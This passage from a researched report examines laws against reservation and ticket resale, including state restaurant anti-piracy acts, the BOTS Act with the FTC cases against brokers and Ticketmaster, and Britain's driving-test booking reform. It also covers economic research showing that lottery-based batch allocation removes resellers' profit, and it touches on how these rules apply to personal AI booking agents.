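Weiss points out that the act doesn't ban the resale of reservations outright. A restaurant could sign an agreement to auction its Saturday tables on Appointment Trader. Unlike the federal law on ticket-buying software, the act doesn't ban bots either. Whether a site complies depends on whether it has the restaurant's written agreement, not on whether the tables were booked by phone or by bots.

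A restaurant can also give its consent indirectly. The act exempts any channel that has a contract with a company the restaurant has authorized to distribute its reservations. If a restaurant has authorized Resy, and Resy has a contract with OpenAI, ChatGPT doesn't need a separate agreement with the restaurant. The developer of an unapproved agent has no such contract. If the act applies to the agent, the developer would have to sign up restaurants one by one or persuade a platform to admit the agent. The act can therefore give approved assistants a legal advantage in addition to the practical one they already have.

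The first draft, printed in New York State Senate's *Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act* (2024), lacked that exemption and let diners and restaurants sue. Legislators dropped the right to sue before the bill passed, though Weiss describes it as part of the law. An amendment, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S777* (2025), then removed a sentence about state agencies bringing proceedings. The act now does not specify who enforces it, so the attorney general presumably does so under that office's general powers.

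### The states that followed

Hawaii, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Illinois passed their own versions of New York's law in 2025. New Jersey's governor signed a version on May 7, 2026, a few weeks before the state hosted World Cup matches. It sets penalties of up to $500 and lets restaurants and consumers sue (Redmond, *New NJ law targets restaurant reservation scalping*, 2026). California's version became law on September 27, 2026, and should take effect on January 1, 2027, the default date given in *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (California Employment Law Report, 2026).

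Some copies of New York's law are broader than the original. Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Restaurants* (2025) also forbids services to "facilitate" or "enable" reservations without written consent. It relies on private lawsuits, which can be brought by the restaurant, the diner, or a booking platform that gets its tables directly from the restaurant. Damages can't exceed the fees the service collected, so an AI agent that charges nothing would owe little, but a court could still order it to stop.

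Florida's ban is similarly broad but has an exception that fits personal booking agents quite well. Under the Florida Legislature's *Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act* (2025), a customer's own "contractual designee" may arrange a personal, nontransferable reservation at no cost to the customer. The designee must give the restaurant the customer's contact details, let the restaurant confirm the booking with the customer, and stop booking there if the restaurant objects. Nevada also exempts certain free bookings when the booker passes on the customer's contact details, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

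According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1640* (2026), California's law forbids anyone to sell or transfer a reservation, or help to do so, for more than they paid for it, unless the restaurant has agreed in writing to the higher price. Without that agreement, someone who got a free reservation at The French Laundry couldn't sell it for even a dollar. The law applies to individuals as well as websites, and anyone who suffers actual harm can sue.

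No group registered opposition to California's bill in the Assembly. OpenTable and Resy both supported it, and Resy had also backed New York's act. The platforms have good reason to want fewer fake bookings, but a written-consent rule also protects them from competitors that want to offer the same tables without a contract.

### A reseller, a diner and a concierge

If a reseller uses a bot to book a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib and lists it on a marketplace without the restaurant's agreement, the marketplace breaks New York's act. The reseller may be liable too, because the penalty extends to anyone who "causes another person to violate" it. If he instead sells the table to a colleague, the act doesn't apply, because no internet service has listed it. California's law would cover that sale if he made a profit.

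A diner whose agent books one table for her own dinner almost certainly doesn't violate New York's act, since she isn't running a reservation service. The company that supplies the agent is less clearly safe. Its product fits the act's definition, because it is an internet service that arranges restaurant reservations for customers, and the company has no contract with the restaurant or its platform. If the agent shows her a choice of available tables, a court might decide that the company has listed them, or it might equally decide that an agent reading OpenTable's page for one person lists nothing. The act's text doesn't settle the question, but the legislature was aiming at resale, which favours the second reading.

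In Florida the company could rely on the exception for a customer's designee, at least if its agent is free. It is less clear whether a booking comes "at no cost" when the customer pays $20 a month for a general-purpose assistant. A service covered by New York's act needs the restaurant's agreement before it starts, while a personal agent in Florida may book until the restaurant tells it to stop. Under the Florida statute only the restaurant can make that decision, but the booking platform's own terms still apply, so OpenTable could close the diner's account over a booking that Florida law allows.

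The hardest case is a concierge who charges, say, $50 to book a table in the client's own name and uses an agent to find it. If he takes orders by phone, he is outside New York's act, as hotel concierges have always been. If he takes them through a website, he arguably sells reservations and needs each restaurant's agreement, although he could argue that he sells his time. Florida's exception wouldn't help him, because he charges a fee. California's law might not cover him, because he never holds the table himself and so has nothing to resell. All of these answers would be the same if he searched by hand instead of using an agent.

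### Enforcement so far

Appointment Trader stopped trading in New York City when the act took effect, which is the clearest result of the law so far. No fine or lawsuit under the act seems to have become public by late 2026. Bots may still be operating despite the site's withdrawal, and Frey predicted that demand would move to illegal channels.

In July 2025 Frey was planning a return to New York with an "AI-concierge". Customers would tell a chatbot what they wanted, and it would connect them with users who could get it. The site would no longer display restaurant rankings or locations. He argued that this would make Appointment Trader more like a search engine, protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It is unclear whether the New York version ever opened.

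Lawyers and legislators who spoke to Columbia News Service doubted that the defence would work. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics said a case would depend on whether the site's activity counted as speech or conduct. Taking a cut of each sale looks a lot like conduct. Frey also claimed that the act covers only services like Resy, which don't get their tables from users. But Resy is exempt because it has contracts with restaurants, so under his interpretation the act wouldn't cover most of the market that prompted it.

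A chatbot that only introduces a diner to a concierge may fall outside New York's law, which forbids a service to list, advertise, promote or sell reservations. Hawaii and Florida closed that gap by adding "facilitate" and "enable" to the forbidden acts.

Enforcement may also cost more than it brings in. The California analysis estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the attorney general pursued cases. With penalties capped at $1,000 a violation, the state would have to win the maximum a few hundred times a year to cover that cost.

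## Ticketmaster, brokers and the BOTS Act

The United States has a federal law against evading sellers' limits on event tickets, but no equivalent for restaurant tables. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, uses this law, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, to sue brokers who buy more tickets than the rules allow. In September 2025 it also sued Ticketmaster, the country's dominant seller of concert tickets, for allegedly letting brokers do this. If the FTC is right, Ticketmaster let brokers break its published rules, which gave them a bigger advantage than any approved restaurant assistant appears to have.

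### What the act forbids

The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* makes it illegal to circumvent controls that a ticket website uses to enforce its posted limits on how many tickets someone can buy or to protect its posted rules on the order of purchases. The act also forbids selling a ticket obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it.

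The act covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events that are open to the public in venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't cover small comedy clubs or restaurants. It counts the right to buy a ticket later as a ticket. The FTC enforces the act as it does its rules on unfair and deceptive practices, and state attorneys general and other state consumer protection officers can sue on behalf of residents. The act doesn't give fans a right to sue. It exempts security research and software used to investigate violations.

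The act's legal test is circumvention, and it mentions bots only in its short title. Someone who evades a purchase limit by hand can violate the act, while a program that buys two tickets without circumventing anything does not. The FTC has described the law more loosely, as one that "outlaws the use of computer software like bots that game the ticket system", which is the typical violation.

### The broker with 13,000 accounts

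The FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, and three of its executives on August 18, 2025. The FTC alleges that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) cites much lower figures from the FTC's complaint, 107,265 tickets and about $5.7 million in revenue between November 2022 and December 2023, but doesn't explain the difference.

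Purchase limits are meant to apply to each person, but websites mostly track accounts. The company allegedly controlled more than 13,000 accounts, some under invented names, some belonging to friends and relatives, and hundreds bought from strangers. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, it used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, so the average per account was below the limit. If each person had bought no more than six, those tickets would have gone to at least 46 buyers. For one Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, it used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets, which would have gone to at least 383 buyers under the limit.

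Key Investment Group had sued the FTC a month earlier. In its *Complaint* (2025), the company maintained that it bought tickets without bots, and it later asked the court to dismiss the FTC's case partly on that ground. The Daily Record (2026) quotes the company's warning that the litigation "threatens to dismantle the secondary ticket market for live events". Key Investment Group also argued that Ticketmaster had known about and approved its actions since at least 2018, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*.

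Judge George Russell refused to dismiss the FTC's case on April 29, 2026. He held that the act "unambiguously applies to 'any person'", whether or not they use a bot. Two senators, including Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, had told the court that they never meant to limit it to bots. Russell put off deciding whether Ticketmaster had encouraged the broker until a later stage, when both sides can present evidence. But he wrote that whether the act applies "does not depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies".

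In June the judge reversed his earlier decision and dismissed the broker's separate suit against the FTC, because the company could raise its constitutional arguments in the main case (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*). The main case doesn't seem to have reached a verdict or settlement by late 2026, so the FTC's numbers remain allegations.

The FTC has since pursued other brokers. *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (Sicurella, 2026) reports that Elite Events and Tickets must pay $300,000 to resolve similar claims. In October 2026, the FTC and the Department of Justice brought a much larger case against REPS & Co, a San Diego broker. The government alleges that the company opened thousands of accounts on Ticketmaster, AXS and other platforms, and made more than $120 million in profit (Houghton, 2026, *Live Music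 Industry News*). Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026) mentions 7,624 tickets to a single Beyoncé show. The alleged total of 18.5 million tickets is nearly 50 times Key Investment Group's, though the two figures may cover different lengths of time.

### The case against Ticketmaster

On September 18, 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. The FTC says Ticketmaster handles about 80% or more of primary ticketing (the first sale of each ticket) at major US concert venues. Ticketmaster also runs a resale marketplace, where brokers can list tickets they bought from Ticketmaster.

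The central allegation is that Ticketmaster knew which brokers were breaking its limits and resold their tickets anyway. In an internal review, the company found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, averaging about 1,270 accounts per broker and 95 tickets per event for the five combined. A senior executive wrote in an email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy".

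The FTC also alleges that Ticketmaster helped brokers through its TradeDesk software, which lets a broker see tickets from many Ticketmaster accounts in one place and manage their resale. According to the FTC, TradeDesk also let Ticketmaster identify brokers who were using hundreds or thousands of accounts to exceed the limits. In 2021 the company considered having an outside firm verify buyers' identities but decided against it because the checks were "too effective".

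The alleged motive is that Ticketmaster collects a fee when it first sells a ticket and another when a broker resells it. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, puts the resale fees in question at $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024. The FTC also alleges that Ticketmaster deceived fans and artists by telling them it imposed strict limits while brokers routinely exceeded them.

Ticketmaster denies breaking the law. In January 2026 it asked the court in Los Angeles to dismiss the case, arguing that the act exists to help ticket issuers and applies only to resellers (Godoy, 2026, *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case*). After the Maryland ruling, Live Nation's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) contrasted the company's position with that of brokers who had circumvented the controls themselves. On September 28 the court refused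 to dismiss the case. Ticketmaster called the lawsuit "misguided" and predicted that it would fail (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*).

In their formal answer in October, the companies accused the FTC of trying to "flip the Act on its head". Houghton (2026) reports in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* that Ticketmaster claims to have spent more than $1 billion since 2010 on fighting scalpers, and to have blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. These figures suggest that Ticketmaster takes unknown bots seriously, but they don't address an allegation about brokers it had already identified.

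Live Nation has a better argument about incentives. A ticket seller with no purchase limits or anti-bot defences can't violate the act, because there is nothing to circumvent. If Ticketmaster is liable whenever a broker gets past its defences, it might be safer dropping the limits, or closing the marketplace where ordinary fans resell tickets they can't use.

The resale clause weakens this objection because it doesn't punish every failure to catch a broker. A seller that took no part in the circumvention and couldn't have controlled it is liable only if it knew or should have known that the tickets were obtained that way. Ticketmaster could keep its limits and refuse to resell tickets for brokers that its own reviews had identified. "Should have known" is a vaguer standard than "knew", so a marketplace that handles millions of tickets has some reason to worry about how a court would apply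 it. The companies also dispute whether running the marketplace counts as selling the tickets.

The companies filed an amended answer with 12 defences on October 29, and on November 19 the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike ten of them. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has proposed October 2028.

### Privileges for brokers

Ticketmaster's purchase policy prohibited brokers from exceeding its ticket limits, such as the six-ticket limit for Taylor Swift concerts. OpenTable's terms similarly prohibit a diner's unapproved agent. The difference, if the FTC's account is accurate, is that Ticketmaster knew about the brokers and let them continue. A platform's published rules may therefore be a poor guide to who actually gets access.

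The brokers' alleged advantages meet two of the five tests for a privileged tier. They got more tickets than anyone else could buy, and the FTC claims that Key Investment Group could also buy them faster than an ordinary customer. Ordinary fans had to compete with the brokers for the same seats, and then could often get those seats only by paying more. Fans are affected the same way whether the platform signed a contract with the broker or only tolerated its purchases.

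Extra accounts also weaken batch allocation, which can otherwise remove the advantage of speed. Suppose 100 fans, with one account each, enter a random draw for ten tickets, with a limit of one ticket per account. Each fan has a 10% chance. If a broker also enters with 100 accounts, it gets five of the ten tickets on average, and each fan's chance falls to 5%. A reliable check that each entry belongs to a different person would help the fans, but Ticketmaster allegedly found this kind of check too effective.

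Some of this may have a more innocent explanation. Identity checks can inconvenience or exclude honest buyers, and software for managing large numbers of tickets isn't harmful in itself. The FTC chose which internal emails to quote, and the companies can give their context at trial. But Ticketmaster has a conflict of interest whatever the emails show, because it collects one set of fees when a fan buys a ticket and goes to the concert, and a second set when a broker resells the ticket through Ticketmaster.

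Resy has no such reason to welcome resellers, because it doesn't earn a second fee when someone sells a table on Appointment Trader. So a platform's decision to admit someone mainly shows that the arrangement suits the platform. Whether it is fair to other buyers depends on what the approved group can do that they can't. What the platform earns from that group is also relevant.

The FTC's two cases also conflict slightly. The more evidence the FTC finds that Ticketmaster tolerated brokers, the more easily Key Investment Group can argue that it didn't circumvent anything, because Ticketmaster had let it in. Russell's comment about enforcement weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it, since failing to enforce a rule is different from permitting someone to break it. If the argument succeeded, a platform could privately exempt favoured customers from limits that everyone else believed were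 in force. The FTC might then have to rely on its claim that Ticketmaster deceived the public.

### Would a fan's own agent break the act?

Suppose a fan asks an AI agent to buy two tickets to a concert with a limit of four. The agent uses her account and card, and Ticketmaster never tries to stop it. She and the agent's developer almost certainly haven't broken the BOTS Act, because nobody has circumvented a control. Ticketmaster could still close her account if its terms ban automated purchases.

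The Maryland opinion makes this a little less certain, because its summary of the FTC's allegations gives Ticketmaster's written purchase policy as an example of a security measure. If a written rule were enough, an agent might violate the act by ignoring a ban on automation, even if no technical barrier blocked it. But the summary isn't a ruling on that point, and the ban would still have to help enforce the purchase limit or maintain the buying order.

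An agent that holds one place in an online queue for one person saves her the wait and doesn't move her ahead of anyone. If it instead takes 20 places under different accounts and keeps the best one, it is doing on a small scale what the brokers allegedly did. That would probably violate the BOTS Act if the site had controls to stop it, even if the fan bought only two tickets.

The BOTS Act is hardest to apply to human verification. If the agent stops at a CAPTCHA and the fan completes it herself, the control has worked as intended. Handing over at this point, as OpenAI trained Operator to do, is therefore legally the safest design. If the agent completes the CAPTCHA, whether it violates the act depends on two questions that the act leaves open.

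Whether the BOTS Act covers a CAPTCHA depends partly on the CAPTCHA's purpose. The act protects only controls that enforce purchase limits or the buying order, so a check meant purely to stop the use of stolen cards might not count. Ticketmaster could reasonably argue that a CAPTCHA at the entrance to its queue protects both the limits and the order, since bots are a common way to evade them.

It is also unclear whether passing a test counts as circumventing it. The fan's lawyer could argue that the agent answered correctly and that the fan kept to the ticket limit and waited her turn. A regulator could reply that the agent is software, which the test exists to keep out. The regulator's reading seems slightly closer to the text, because the act's prohibition depends on what the control is used for, not on whether this particular buyer took too many tickets.

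Kelley Drye's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, a law firm's guide, calls the act's language "quite broad" and warns that a security measure doesn't have to be particularly robust for the act to protect it. This suggests that an agent's developer should be careful, because even a CAPTCHA that a modern AI model can solve easily could count.

The FTC is unlikely to pursue a fan over two tickets. Its recent cases involve brokers with large numbers of tickets, and the senators' brief to the Maryland court described the root problem as scalpers who cheated and enriched themselves at consumers' expense. Civil penalties also require actual knowledge of the violation, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances, which would protect many fans who didn't know how their agent got past a check. The FTC would be much more likely to pursue a company that sold an agent to thousands of people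 and advertised that it could beat Ticketmaster's checks. Neither the FTC nor a court seems to have said publicly how the act applies to a personal AI agent.

An approved agent avoids most of this uncertainty because it uses a connection Ticketmaster built for it and doesn't need to get past a check. As with New York's restaurant law, the platform's consent can give one company's users legal safety as well as better access. A small developer whose unapproved agent buys the same two tickets in the same queue would have to accept the legal risk or have the agent stop at every CAPTCHA.

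### What ticket sellers let AI assistants do

So far, ticket sellers have mostly opened their services to AI for finding events. Ticketmaster became the first music partner of Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026. Schwenger (2026), in *Ticketmaster wird erster Musikpartner für Metas KI-Agenten*, describes the purpose as helping fans discover live events. Google's AI Mode also searches for event tickets. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to find me a Broadway show* describes trying ChatGPT's live events search in New York.

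SeatGeek and Ticketmaster have also introduced AI tools for ticket searches, according to PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search* (2026). Such tools are useful when there are hundreds of listings and the fan has particular requirements, such as four seats together near an aisle. They don't help fans get through the queue when a popular tour goes on sale.

StubHub, a large resale marketplace, was one of Operator's launch partners. It is unclear whether StubHub or SeatGeek would now admit other developers' agents.

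Ticketmaster seems to be preparing for agents to play a larger role. In October 2026 it bought Ragie.ai, a start-up that supplies AI agents and assistants with relevant information. It also hired one executive to lead a data science group whose work includes blocking bots, and another to run identity and access. The same technology could help Ticketmaster recognise a fan's agent and limit it to one place in the queue, or admit its partners' agents and block the rest.

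None of the announced partnerships offers early access, a better place in a queue or a higher purchase limit. So far, approved ticket assistants seem to offer convenience, much as the restaurant assistants do. The BOTS Act might not prevent Ticketmaster from offering them such advantages. If Ticketmaster gave one partner's agents a ten-minute head start, the agents wouldn't have to circumvent anything, because Ticketmaster would have let them in early. But it could still be deceptive for Ticketmaster to keep the head start secret while telling everyone else to wait their turn. The FTC now alleges something similar about its purchase limits.

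## Driving tests and public appointments

Britain's driving-test agency does not allow AI assistants to book tests, and since May 2026 it has been illegal to book a car test for someone else. The agency used to approve driving instructors to book for their pupils, but it now bars both them and resellers. It still allocates tests first come, first served. Economists who have studied similar systems blame that rule for resale and propose a lottery instead.

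### Why learners paid resellers

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs driving tests in England, Scotland and Wales. The average wait for a car test was 22 weeks in September 2025, compared with just over five weeks in early 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Watchdog urges DVSA to address driving test delay backlog*. At 70% of test centres, the wait had reached the 24-week maximum. DVSA had missed about 1.1 million tests in the first year of the pandemic and then struggled to recruit examiners. After 19 recruitment campaigns, it had only 83 more examiners in September 2025 than in 2021.

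A weekday driving test costs £62, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) cites reports of learners paying third parties up to £500. About one in three learners in a DVSA survey had used a third party to get a slot.

The way DVSA releases tests gives software an advantage. According to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*, a new week of tests opens at 6am every Monday, 24 weeks ahead. Earlier tests appear at any time, when another learner cancels or an examiner has spare hours. DVSA doesn't send alerts, and most centres have no waiting list, so a learner who wants an earlier date has to keep checking. The website temporarily blocks people who search too often.

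### Only learners may book

DVSA announced its reform in November 2025 and introduced it in three stages. Since March 31, 2026, learners have been able to change a booking only twice, instead of six times. On May 12, it became illegal for anyone but the learner to book the test. Changing, swapping or cancelling a test for a learner is banned only by the booking service's terms, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). Since June 9, learners have been able to move a test only to one of the three nearest centres, which discourages them from booking somewhere they never intend to go.

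Those terms also forbid apps, bots and automated services, including ones that only look for cancellations, according to DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026). DVSA can warn a learner who breaks the terms, withdraw her right to book online, or cancel her test. If she sent her own AI agent to book one test, she could argue that she had made the booking herself and obeyed the law, but she would still have broken the terms. A diner who uses an unapproved agent on OpenTable is in much the same position, except that the diner can switch to an approved agent, ChatGPT, while the learner has none.

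The ban relies partly on learners declaring honestly that they are the person taking the test, and DVSA added no further identity checks to online booking in May. Swaps have stricter checks, because both learners must be available by phone at the same time to confirm who they are and that they agree. This makes it much harder to sell a test booked in another learner's name, but does less to stop a service from booking in a customer's name if it already has her details. In late November 2026, the Driving Test Cancellations 4 All website, which publishes *Driving test booking updates for learner drivers*, still offered to search for cancellations, though the offer doesn't prove that the service works.

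Until January 2025, driving instructors could book tests for people they weren't teaching, according to Auto Express' *Driving test booking rules shake-up* (2026). After that they could book only for their own pupils, and since May 2026 they haven't been able to book for anyone. They also can't see which tests are available, or see their pupils' bookings on DVSA's business website. They can still register their working hours, so that a pupil who enters the instructor's reference number can't pick a time when the instructor is busy.

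Some instructors had used their access to plan their diaries and manage bookings between pupils. One instructor, who has taught since 2004, asked DVSA to let instructors see available tests without being able to book them. DVSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would have to consider issues including learners' consent and data protection. These seem weak reasons for hiding a list of free times, which need not contain anyone's personal data.

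DVSA has a better case for ending instructors' bookings. An instructor who can move tests between pupils gives those pupils modestly privileged access, while learners without such an instructor have to compete for whatever tests are left. According to DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service*, responses to its consultation were split, but most learners wanted full control of their bookings.

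The rule is hardest on people who can't easily manage a booking themselves. A parent or instructor may help, but the learner has to make the booking. DVSA now plans to let eligible learners who need extra support formally appoint someone to manage the booking for them. This would bring back approved intermediaries, but only for those learners.

### Results after four months

DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) compares the booking service at the end of March with the end of July:

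| Measure | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Weeks until at least 10% of a week's tests are free | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Tests still available to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Median wait between booking and taking a test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

The first three measures improved, but the median wait got longer. DVSA says it expected the longer wait because it had closed the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. That is plausible, since learners who would have paid for an early date had to wait longer, while people searching by hand found more tests available. The median had fallen to 10.3 weeks for tests taken in October.

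It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new rules. DVSA had 10.9% more examiners in July than a year earlier, which alone would have made more tests available. It carried out 197,295 tests that month, its highest monthly total ever and about 15% more than in July 2025. DVSA acknowledges that the booking reforms are only one cause. In the AA's *Changes to driving test booking system May 2026* (2026), its driving school doubted that the reforms would be a "silver bullet" and called for a relentless focus on recruiting and keeping examiners.

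DVSA told instructors in May that the purpose was fairness and that waits might stay about the same. The August figures are a poor test of fairness because they don't include how many learners still pay a third party or how much they pay. Repeating the survey that found one in three learners had used a third party would be a much better test.

### How speed becomes profit

Other public services have had the same problem. In Ireland, a minister blamed third-party apps for adding to the driving-test backlog (Clarke, 2026, *Minister warns booking driving tests through third-party apps is creating a backlog*). Resellers of appointments at prestigious Chinese hospitals have charged up to 50 times the official price. At German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai, people paid as much as $500 for visa appointments that were officially free.

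To stop the resale of appointments, the German Foreign Office tried offering more of them, delaying the release of cancelled ones, outsourcing the service and giving out some slots by email. Resale continued, and the ministry asked economists for help. In *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems*, Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2021) explain why resale is profitable and propose an alternative booking system.

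In the model, a reseller can pay a fixed cost to enter the market and set a price. Each person who needs an appointment then decides whether to buy from him or apply directly. When slots are released first come, first served, his software is always faster than direct applicants, so he can take every slot under invented names. When he finds a customer, he cancels a booking and immediately rebooks the slot in the customer's name. Direct applicants get nothing, so people should buy if the appointment is worth more to them than his price. He makes a profit if his sales bring in more than the cost of entering.

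Checking names at the appointment doesn't stop resale, because the slot is in the customer's real name by then. Even a ban on changing names isn't enough, because people who know the reseller will be first can give him their details before the slots open. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021) point out in *Allocation of online appointments* that releasing slots at unpredictable times makes the problem worse, because software, unlike people, can watch constantly. DVSA releases its most valuable tests, the early ones, at unpredictable times.

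Legal bans have a mixed record too. California outlawed the resale of driving-licence appointments in 2019, but Hagenbach and Kübler report that resellers carried on by claiming to sell a service instead. Britain's law closes that loophole by forbidding the booking itself. But the model implies that a service willing to break the law could still attract customers if it were fast enough to find early tests. DVSA has limited who may request a test, but requesting one first is still as much of an advantage as before.

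### Why a draw removes the profit

Hakimov and colleagues propose a form of batch allocation in which each person can make one request during a period such as a day. If there are more requests than appointments, the system assigns the appointments at random. Cancelled appointments go into the next batch.

If *d* people apply directly for *m* slots and the reseller submits *a* requests, each request has an *m*/(*d* + *a*) chance of getting a slot when requests outnumber slots. Requests made through the reseller have the same chance as direct ones, so the reseller has no advantage to sell.

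Suppose five people want four appointments. One of them values an appointment at €80, and a reseller charges €40 if he gets her one. If slots are released first come, first served, the reseller can take all four, so she gets nothing by applying directly and gains €40 if he finds her an appointment. If applications are collected in a batch and the slots are assigned by lottery, her chance is 80% whether she applies directly or uses the reseller. Applying directly is then worth €64 to her on average, compared with €32 through the reseller.

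The reseller could add five requests under invented names. There would then be ten requests for four slots, and everyone's chance, including his customers', would fall to 40%. If an invented name won, he couldn't transfer the appointment, because cancelling it would send it to the next draw. So adding fake requests reduces his sales.

He might still threaten to flood it unless somebody paid him. Hakimov and colleagues show in a 2019 draft of the paper that this can work in theory, because someone who badly needs an appointment may pay to protect her own chances. But one payment is enough to stop him, so he can expect only about one customer, who would have to cover all his costs.

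If each person can enter the draw only once, the operator could admit every user-authorised AI booking agent without changing anyone's odds. It could also ban some of them without doing much harm, since their users would have time to enter by hand.

### The laboratory test

Hakimov and colleagues tested the idea on 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin, in 40 groups of six. One member of each group played the reseller and five played people seeking appointments. Each round had four appointments. All five seekers needed one in half the rounds, and only three did in the rest.

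Each seeker privately learned what an appointment was worth to her that round, between 50 and 100 points. The reseller paid 150 points to enter and chose a price between 15 and 85 points. Under first-come-first-served release, he could book as many slots as he liked before anyone else could. In the batch system, he could submit up to ten million requests. The groups played 40 rounds in blocks of five and faced each combination of booking system and demand twice. Participants earned two cents for each point in one randomly chosen block.

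The results from the second time round, when everyone had some experience, were:

| | First come, five seekers | First come, three seekers | Batch, five seekers | Batch, three seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers who entered | 79% | 47% | 20.5% | 7.5% |
| Resellers' average profit per round | 22.8 | about −20 | −22.7 | −10 |
| Seekers' average payoff per round | 37 | 55 | 69 | 74 |

The profit figures include resellers who stayed out and made nothing. The payoffs with five seekers are adjusted because only four of the five could get an appointment.

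Resellers made money only when there were too few slots and they were released first come, first served. Even then, they earned less than the 70 points the model predicted, partly because seekers refused to buy in about a quarter of the cases where buying would have left them better off. Some may have wanted to punish the reseller, and others may not have realised that he would take every slot.

In the batch system with five seekers, 29 of the 40 resellers entered in the first round and six in the last. They entered 137 times and made a profit twice, of 15 points. Every group used first-come-first-served release before the batch system, so some resellers might have stopped entering just because they had more experience. But resellers came back when first-come-first-served release returned later in the session, which suggests that the booking rule caused the decline.

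When appointments were scarce, seekers got about 90% of them under both the batch system and first-come-first-served release. Seekers were better off under the batch system because they didn't have to pay a reseller. With three seekers, the batch system also wasted fewer appointments, leaving about 5% of seekers without one, compared with 15 to 20% under the other system.

Resale did shift appointments towards people who valued them more, as defenders of restaurant resale would expect. But every seeker started with the same budget, so differences in wealth couldn't affect who bought.

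The participants had also read the rules, passed a quiz and played 40 rounds. Someone who needs one visa or one driving test gets much less practice and might keep paying a reseller who no longer improves her chances, so a public office would have to explain the new system well.

### Delay and identity

Allocating appointments by draw makes people wait for an answer. Hagenbach and Kübler suggest collecting requests for a week at French prefectures, where foreigners apply for residence permits. A longer period gives everyone time to apply but delays the result. For driving tests that DVSA releases 24 weeks ahead, waiting an extra week would hardly matter.

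A weekly draw would come too late to fill a test that somebody cancels the day before, leaving the examiner with nobody to test. DVSA could use daily draws for most cancellations and keep first-come-first-served release for the last day or two. Cancellation finders would still have an advantage in booking those late slots, but only for learners who could take a test at almost no notice. Batch allocation also suits same-day restaurant tables and medical appointments badly, because a draw could come too late to fill them.

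The same person can also lose the draw several times. The office could give people an extra entry for each draw they lose, and let them rank the times they prefer. A waiting list would be more predictable in one respect, and an instructor has asked DVSA for one at each test centre. DVSA replied that this would be a significant change and would need careful consideration. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that waiting lists also defeat resellers, but people may not know their date until late, and some join long before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the waiting list for rented flats had reached 20 years, parents signed up newborn babies.

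A refundable deposit doesn't work as well as either, though it sounds simpler. In an example from the appendix of Hakimov and colleagues' paper, 20 people compete for 15 slots released first come, first served, with a deposit of 2 on each slot. The reseller charges 28, sells about 14 slots and still expects a profit of 259. The deposit stops him from holding slots he can't sell, but he can still charge people for booking faster than they can.

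Batch allocation depends most of all on identity checks. The platform has to reject repeated requests from one person, and somebody has to check at the appointment that the right person has come, which visa offices and driving examiners have to do anyway. Without that check, resellers can enter thousands of invented names and sell the appointments they win, much as ticket brokers can with thousands of accounts.

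Collecting everyone's requests shows how many people want an appointment, which bots have made hard for DVSA to judge. It also gives each applicant proof of having tried to get one, which foreigners in France have needed when asking a court to order an appointment. But Hagenbach and Kübler warn that an office holding a list of applicants could start choosing among them before the draw.

### Draws for tickets and tables

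Wimbledon and some baseball teams have used draws to sell tickets. For the 2018 football World Cup, FIFA collected applications for each match and price category and drew lots where there were too many. Resale continued, which Hakimov and colleagues attribute to weak identity checks. Organisers often announce name checks at the gate but then avoid them, perhaps because of the cost or because they want a full stadium.

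There seems to be little published evidence on draws for campsites or restaurant tables. A restaurant could check names more easily than a stadium, since it greets a few dozen guests an evening. Hakimov and colleagues think a draw with such checks would end the resale of restaurant tables, but they doubt many restaurants would want one, because some may prefer customers who will pay the most. A restaurant like Bungalow, whose chef objects to anyone selling his tables, would have more reason to try a draw, at least for tables it releases weeks in advance.

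## Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out

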